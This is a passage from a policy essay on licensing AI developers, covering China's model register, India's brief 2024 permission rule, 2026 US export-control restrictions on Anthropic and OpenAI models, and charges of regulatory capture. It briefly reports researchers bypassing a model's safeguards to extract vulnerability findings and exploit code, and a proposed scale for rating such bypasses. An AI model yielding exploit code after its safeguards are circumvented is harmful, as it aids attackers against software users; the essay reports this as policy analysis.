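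Established developers may still have an advantage. The register lists families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, and Qian found that very few developers had refiled after updating a model. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and regulators may examine new versions privately. If they do not, a developer's first clearance also covers much more capable successors and works almost like a developer licence, even though the system does not consider a company's record. An incumbent could then release its next model at once, while a newcomer would wait up to five months.

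### How many firms got in

The number of filed services has grown every year. The annual figures below come from the Carnegie Endowment for 2023, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024 and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025. The latest total, for the end of October 2026, is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

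| Period | New filings | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on filed models by the same date.

These are counts of services, and one company may have several. The best guide to the number of firms is the separate register of algorithms, where Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. The system has not reserved the market for a few large companies. About 76 per cent of the organisations had only one entry, and the five with the most, led by Tencent with 33 and ByteDance with 23, had 105 between them, less than 2 per cent of the total.

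Most of those thousands of organisations are far from the frontier, so the young laboratories are a better test. DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that already owned powerful Nvidia processors, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. It first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024. Seven months later it released R1, which the Carnegie Endowment considered comparable to the most advanced American models. Moonshot, another start-up founded in 2023, filed its Kimi model and released several new versions in 2025. Two more start-ups, Z.ai and MiniMax, filed nearly a year before the other young laboratories, and both have since listed in Hong Kong. In July 2026 Merits & Tree reported that Z.ai had raised about HK$31.4 billion in a single share sale.

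DeepSeek and Moonshot had no record of safe frontier development when they started. If China had required one in 2023, neither could have applied on its own. Instead, they needed money, chips, engineers and a model that could pass the tests.

The delay had some effect. Qian noticed a jump in filings of newly developed models about six months after R1 came out, which is consistent with companies rushing to respond and then waiting for clearance. But every new entrant faced the same wait. There is less evidence on cost. The Carnegie Endowment calls the final rules still highly burdensome but does not quantify the burden, and local governments offset part of it. Dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

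Those rewards also make the totals harder to interpret, since some companies may file mainly to collect them. The regulator publishes only successful registrations, not the number of refusals or abandoned applications, so outsiders can't calculate a newcomer's chance of success or tell whether it is lower than an incumbent's.

### Why this is weak evidence for other countries

Chinese reviewers largely check what a chatbot will say. The measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion or damages the nation's image. CSET counted more than 30 specific risks in a 2024 technical document that preceded the national standard. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, would concern regulators in any country, while others involve answers about China's political system and history. The regulator's audits have focused on politically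 sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

A young company can pass that kind of test without a track record. It can filter keywords, retrain the model and retry the questions until the answers are acceptable, and the official can see the result. A licence meant to prevent the theft of a model, or a loss of control during training, would depend on how the company behaves when no official is watching. China's experience therefore provides little evidence on whether a regulator could safely admit newcomers under such a licence.

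The Chinese state can also be relaxed about entry because it has many other ways to control a company afterwards. After the success of DeepSeek's R1, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. During an earlier crackdown, the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and state bodies acquired board seats at some technology firms. An American or European licensing authority would have no comparable powers, so it might reasonably want to know more about an applicant before granting a licence.

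Finally, China's young laboratories developed in a market that censorship and regulation shielded from the main Western competitors. Foreign companies do have some presence there. Apple, for example, extended the filing for its AI features to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a Yicai headline. But a start-up in Beijing did not have to compete with ChatGPT for customers while it waited for clearance, whereas a start-up in London would.

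### India's two-week permission rule

India tried requiring prior permission for some AI models in March 2024 but dropped the requirement almost immediately. On 1 March, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Ministers had recently objected to an answer that Google's Gemini gave about the prime minister, Narendra Modi. The advisory did not define an under-tested model or explain how a company should apply, what officials would look for or how long a decision would take.

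Start-up founders protested within days. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, who was developing AI tools for Indian farmers, described it as terrible and demotivating. On 4 March the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on social media that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups were exempt.

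The exemption answered the complaint about entry but left the rule with little logic, because the advisory was about models that nobody had tested properly, and a small new company is at least as likely as Google to release one. The exemption also existed only in the minister's posts, so investors could hardly rely on it. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement for everyone and asked platforms to label under-tested models instead.

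The rule did not last long enough to show how it would have affected entry. It does show how quickly a permission requirement can lose support when newcomers cannot tell whether it covers them or how to satisfy it. China's regulator met similar resistance in 2023, but it had published its text as a draft for comment and could relax the training data standard while keeping the review.

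## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

The United States also began to control the release of AI models in 2026, but less openly than China. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by sending it a private letter, and persuaded another company to delay a launch. Congress passed no law on the subject, and the president disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials decided case by case, and Anthropic's strong reputation for safety did not prevent the forced withdrawal.

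### From the June order to the release of GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, traces the government's intervention to that announcement. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars interpreting the section as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

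Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

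Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

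On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited group of trusted organisations to use Mythos again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

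Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and told the government who was taking part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the long-term default.

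The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the government's decision a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

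### A framework that only some companies have seen

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, officials discussed it at the White House with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). The government would share details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

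On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction. On 9 September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right urged the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

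The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders have had to infer how the system works from the executive order, letters to companies and officials' remarks.

### How the system works as a gate

| Decision | Who makes it | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as "covered frontier models" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | The test concerns cyber capabilities; the benchmark is classified |
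| How early the government sees a model | The developer, under the voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners |
| Which partners get early access | The developer and the government together | No selection criteria |
| Whether to restrict a model | The Commerce Department, under export law | No general rule |

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not the public, so customers may have to wait longer. For Mythos, the first partners were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. For GPT-5.6, officials reportedly approved customers one at a time, and the eligibility criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary lead the work jointly, as 高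 reports.

A developer may decline to take part, but it then risks an export control. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also confirmed that the June letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, and said it didn't need one.

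Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered the letter unprecedented. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export unless it transfers technology or source code. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, although the second power concerns only particular countries.

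Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "release" and therefore as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this covers Fable's users, who send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory might send huge numbers of prompts and train its own model on the answers (distillation). But the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of extraction alone may not make access an export.

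Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on the challenge.

Anthropic faced a real licence requirement, because it could not lawfully give a foreigner access to Fable without permission. OpenAI received a request that it could legally have refused. Conner argues that this difference meant little in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In both cases the government judged a model, as under China's rules, and had no formal procedure for judging the company.

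### The administration's reasons, and its critics

Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The staggered launch of GPT-5.6 was supposed to give American intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments could use it. Mayer Brown thought the reported abilities of Fable and Mythos gave a factual basis to the concern about foreign military intelligence. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return as soon as possible.

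Kessler told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also makes its own. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted for commercial reasons, but a system that responds to reports from competitors needs a way to check them.

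Conner, who works on technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the secrecy and to the lack of explicit authority from Congress. He gives two hypothetical examples of what could happen as things stand. The government could secretly give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model but allow the release of one from a rival in which his family had invested.

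Free-market groups make a similar complaint. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised the process because its criteria and the names of the covered companies and trusted partners are secret. The James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a tool of political power. It preferred a proposal by Dean Ball, who also made the case for regulating companies with Ramakrishnan, and Kevin Frazier. Under their plan, laboratories would agree to share any model that has materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. This would need no new legal powers.

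In Congress, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

The White House largely left smaller developers and open-source companies out of its discussions of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A start-up with a closed model could therefore have to decide whether to join the process without having seen its terms, while larger rivals can plan their launches around those terms.

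The exemption for open-weight models lets some newcomers avoid the release controls. But it is a poor guide to risk, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable.

### What Anthropic's safety record was worth

Anthropic had more evidence of careful work than most applicants for a licence could offer. For nearly two years, it had worked with the government to test models before release. Before launching Fable, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. The company, outside testers, and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Since about late April, Anthropic had worked with officials on the approach set out in the June order.

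None of this prevented the letter of 12 June. Officials may still have considered Anthropic's record, because a good history would not make a dangerous flaw in the current model any safer. If they believed they had found one, they had reason to act against any company. But a good record could reasonably have earned Anthropic a telephone call and two days to examine the evidence before it had to cut off its customers. Some past-conduct tests offer lighter review of this kind, but the government had no written procedure for it.

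Anthropic's conduct may have helped it get the models back. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the company had worked with the government to address the risks, with "significant progress". An administration source told Axios that Anthropic "has worked positively with the government" (*Scoop*, 27 June 2026). Both comments appear to refer to its cooperation after the ban rather than its earlier safety work. The new filter alone could also explain the decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

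Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. In February the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to agree on how the military could use the company's Claude models. The two sides went to court. Allen describes the government's conduct as retaliation against a company for keeping its limits on how its technology could be used.

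A reviewer scoring Anthropic's reputation could interpret this dispute in opposite ways. A company that gives up a large customer to keep its own limits may be more likely to keep its safety promises when they become expensive. But a defence official may conclude from the same refusal that the company is unreliable in an emergency. A rule that only tells officials to consider "reputation" lets them choose either interpretation.

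Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some observers suspected a link with the February dispute. Anthropic found that older models could do the same things, and Commerce did not restrict those models, which lends the suspicion some support. But Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, so officials could reasonably have worried that a way around Fable's safeguards would eventually expose much more dangerous abilities. The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, and lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. The public evidence doesn't establish a political motive.

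The US government's control of model releases in 2026 reveals a conflict of interest, because the Defense Department has a say in whether a developer it is fighting in court can sell its product. On 27 June, Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, which is part of the department. The executive order also makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are covered.

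No published criterion refers to a developer's record. The order bases coverage on a model's cyber capabilities, and the "trusted partners" are the organisations that receive a model early, not its developers. A developer's conduct still matters in less formal ways. Anthropic could face new controls if it breaks the commitments in Lutnick's letter. This arrangement resembles the conditional licence that Altman and Graham discussed in 2023, but it applies only to Anthropic. Kessler's warning also gives every developer reason to think that staying out of the voluntary process will count against it. The unpublished framework may contain other tests of conduct.

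### When a good record means good relations

Officials who must decide whether to trust a company without written criteria will rely on their own dealings with it, such as whether it answered their questions, offered help or criticised them in public. Some of this is useful evidence, since a company that answers questions promptly may also report accidents promptly. But these dealings mostly show how a company treats officials, and a careless developer can treat officials very well.

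Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before GPT-5.6's release, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026). The talks may have been good safety oversight, or a negotiation in which access to two cabinet members mattered more than the test results. Outsiders can't tell which, and they lost one source of evidence when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

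A newcomer is at a particular disadvantage because it has had no chance to build such relationships and may be unable to afford them. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to set up teams dedicated to the government's priorities and to provide significant computing power for official testing. This could improve safety, but if officials come to see such offers as a sign of good character, a rich developer will look more trustworthy than a poor one with equally good safeguards.

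Courts offer less protection here than they ordinarily would. Section 5(c) of the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Export Control Reform Act, on which Commerce relied, also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review, in which a judge can ask for an agency's reasons and overturn its decision if they are arbitrary. A challenger must generally argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, for example through a prior restraint on speech.

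Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid suing, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for their next model. Anthropic objected publicly to the June letter but complied, and one of its customers brought the challenge.

A formal test of past conduct would face the same problem if it were worded as loosely as the "reputation" factor in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. That bill at least provided for an appeals board and access to the courts, while the 2026 system has given officials similar discretion without those protections.

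### Proposals to repair the system

Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish the technical features that make a model a concern and list such models in an existing temporary category of export controls. Developers would then know roughly which models the controls covered. Just Security called for public guidance on the threat behind the June letter, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. A company could then fix its model before officials acted, and outsiders could see whether officials treated similar models alike.

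Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The draft has four measures: how much a technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, since other models could do the same work. Commerce might disagree, but it would have to explain why. The scale needs independent scrutiny because it would be used to judge the companies drafting it, among others.

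Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to override the decision. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases if it comes from a statute and the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Frazier and Ball's proposal would be quicker to adopt, but Commerce would keep its export powers. Unless Congress limited those too, companies would still be cooperating under threat.

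Time limits would matter most to a firm with little money. The order's 30-day limit applies only to how early the government receives a model, and officials have no deadline for finishing a review or lifting a restriction. Romney's 2024 bill set a deadline for each review.

The administration has a reasonable case for keeping some things secret. A published cyber benchmark might show foreign agencies which attacks American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. These reasons do not justify secrecy about deadlines, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the kinds of past conduct that count against a developer.

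A published conduct rule could count only proven violations from a fixed list, which would make it narrower than the 2024 bill's reputation score. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon would then be irrelevant. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so they might not review a decision closely, but they could at least check that the reason given was on the list.

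## The laboratories' own proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for federal oversight in 2026. Companies seldom ask for tighter rules, and critics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Anthropic's latest plan "regulatory capture". Neither company asked Congress to make a developer's first licence depend on its past conduct. But if Congress did want such a test, these companies would have a large say in its design, so it matters whether the charge is fair.

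### Anthropic's two plans

The first plan appeared on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable and Mythos. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models with aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. He had previously favoured disclosure laws because he thought stricter laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main risks.

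Under the June plan, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks arrive sooner. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. The government could block the release of any model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four areas and protected against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

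This is mainly a system for approving models, but two of the duties concern the company, which would have to protect its model weights to a high standard and report safety incidents promptly. A newcomer could get its first model approved without a track record. It would need money for security, and perhaps for the tests, before it had much revenue.

The second plan, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, goes much further. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". A newsletter essay by Parekh (2026), *AI*, explains how these would work. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test it, and the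 government could halt a training run as well as a release. The evaluators would have employee-level access, as bank examiners do. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, considers the power to halt training "close to a license to train".

The speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successor. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thought the new promise amounted to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

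The November plan applies tests and capability thresholds to models and uses embedded evaluators to watch how companies work. Ball and Ramakrishnan had such supervision of companies in mind when they compared AI with banking. After a few years, the evaluators would know a good deal about which developers keep their promises, but Amodei did not propose using that knowledge to decide who may enter.

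Parekh's companion essay says that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small firm would therefore have no compliance costs until it came close, when it would suddenly need to host evaluators and carry out risk assessments. The waiting period would hurt the leader most. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days could use up much of a lead. A newcomer with its first frontier model would have to wait too, but the speed limit would not stop it from selling the model in the meantime.

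### OpenAI's blueprint and the White House commitment

OpenAI published its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June. Khan (2026) examined what it would take to make the blueprint work, in a provision-by-provision commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn the common elements of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law that would override the states' own. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

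The evaluation covers the model, while the audit covers the company. The deadline would protect a newcomer from the open-ended delay that Anthropic risked in June, but it would also limit the check to what CAISI's staff could complete in time. OpenAI wrote that the framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law", but Khan notes that the audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The blueprint did not settle where the threshold would lie or who would pay for compliance, and the burden on start-ups depends on both.

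Khan's main worry is that Congress could remove the duties imposed by state laws before anything replaced them. Congress could override those laws in a single vote, whereas CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring loss of control or AI-driven AI research. In the meantime, every developer, large or small, would face a lighter burden.

On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. It called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Parekh points out that the proposal gives the government no role and contains no means of enforcement. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. As it stands, the proposal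 would place no burden on newcomers, because nobody could make them comply.

The administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies' promises are called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes them as a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the plan also covers oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves", press ahead and project optimism.

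The commitment concerns how companies run themselves, not whether a particular model is safe. A newcomer is legally free to ignore it. But it could put the newcomer at a disadvantage later if a licensing authority adopted it as the definition of responsible conduct, because six incumbents would have agreed on that standard with the White House before the newcomer existed.

### How capture happens

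The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit, contrary to the general assumption that governments regulate them to protect the public. An industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new trunk airlines since 1938.

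Regulatory capture happens partly because a few firms share the gains from a protective rule, while many people share its cost. Suppose a rule keeps out a rival, raising the profits of five AI companies by $200 million each and making 500 million users each pay $2 more a year. Each company could sensibly spend millions lobbying for the rule. No user would spend a day fighting it to save $2, and most would never learn it existed. The rival might have fought hard against the rule, but it may not exist yet.

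Capture can happen without bribery or even a conscious wish to help the industry. Officials need information that the companies hold. Khan notes that evaluating a frontier model requires access to it, the latest methods and the developers' own talent, all of which the US government currently lacks. If officials learn what is practical mainly from developers, they may come to share the developers' view of what is reasonable. People also move between laboratories and regulators. A former laboratory employee brings a regulator badly needed knowledge, along with old friendships and assumptions, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to make enemies there. The three-year employment limits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill addressed this problem but would also have excluded many of the people best able to do the work.

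Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete. The pattern fits the theory well, but it shows only that the rules matched the interests of powerful groups, not what those groups did to get those rules.

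### What would prove it

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars and commentators have often diagnosed capture on too little evidence. On the book's definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly directs that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture says that anyone alleging it needs a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused it.

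A firm's gain from a rule is therefore not enough to show capture. Seat belt laws enrich seat belt makers, but they also save lives, and the makers may have had little to do with passing them. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but it still does some good. The remedy for weak capture is usually to repair the rule rather than abolish it.

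By this standard, nobody can yet show that Anthropic or OpenAI has captured federal AI licensing. Neither company's plan is law, so the charge is a prediction about how the plans would work. People disagree most about the first condition, often because they disagree about the size of the risk. If frontier models could cause a catastrophe, mandatory tests serve the public even if Anthropic passes them more easily than its rivals, but if the danger is exaggerated, the tests are mostly an obstacle to competition.

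Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out rivals. The part of OpenAI's blueprint that would override state laws deserves more scrutiny for this kind of capture than its audits do. The blueprint alone doesn't show whether OpenAI intended the gap that Khan fears.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They most often named the following channels of influence.

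| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the industry | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people of high standing | 7 |
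| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

These counts show how many interviews raised each channel, not how much influence each one had, and 17 experts are too few to represent the whole field. The study still shows how little of the suspected influence resembles the popular picture of a lobbyist asking for a favour. A company that persuades officials to think about safety in terms of its own framework has set the agenda, even if it never mentions a rival.

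### The case against the laboratories

Sacks concentrates on cost. In a reply to the November plan, he called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and argued that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He would rather rely on product liability than an approval system, according to a September report (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

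Sacks has also suggested that somebody "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which set off the autumn's calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Proof of this would bear on intent, Carpenter's third condition, but it would not show that the proposed tests were bad for the public.

Advocates of open models have made the accusation for longer. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Open-model advocates have a particular reason to worry about rules like Amodei's, because he wants the government to be able to reverse a release, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A developer of open models would also struggle to enforce a waiting period on people who had copied its model.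 Such rules could end frontier open models without mentioning them, and businesses that now run free models would have to buy access from the companies that proposed the rules. Safety advocates reply that these releases are dangerous precisely because they can't be recalled, which can be true even if the rules would also benefit the companies that proposed them.

The critics also have commercial interests. LeCun's employer gave its models away and stood to lose from limits on that practice. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang has opposed Amodei over open models and China all year. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies train AI.

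Another objection is that a joint slowdown resembles a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce. Each member of a cartel can gain by secretly producing more, so these agreements tend to collapse unless somebody enforces them. A law could enforce a slowdown among AI companies. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A cartel would want such a law, and so would a company that sincerely feared losing ground to a careless rival. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and its recommended 60 to 90 is equally ambiguous, since the company may want others to carry the burden or may only be unable to carry it alone.

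The details of Amodei's plan make it a poor design for a cartel, though they don't rule out a commercial motive. In September he considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, which would have worked like a production quota. By November he preferred capability thresholds, because they would reward developers for making models safer. Any company that met the safety conditions could proceed, whether incumbent or newcomer. He also argued that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry writing rules for its own benefit would probably have asked for that protection.

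### How well the replies work

Supporters of these plans make four main replies, which defend tests of models reasonably well but a test of past conduct much less well.

One reply is that the rules would cover only a few very large companies. Sacks's small custom models would fall outside Amodei's plan, unless the law counted an adapted version of a frontier model as a new one. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, so a later Congress might widen the law. The exemption also does not help the newcomer that matters most for competition, the one about to catch up, which would reach Khan's tollbooth just as it began to threaten the incumbents.

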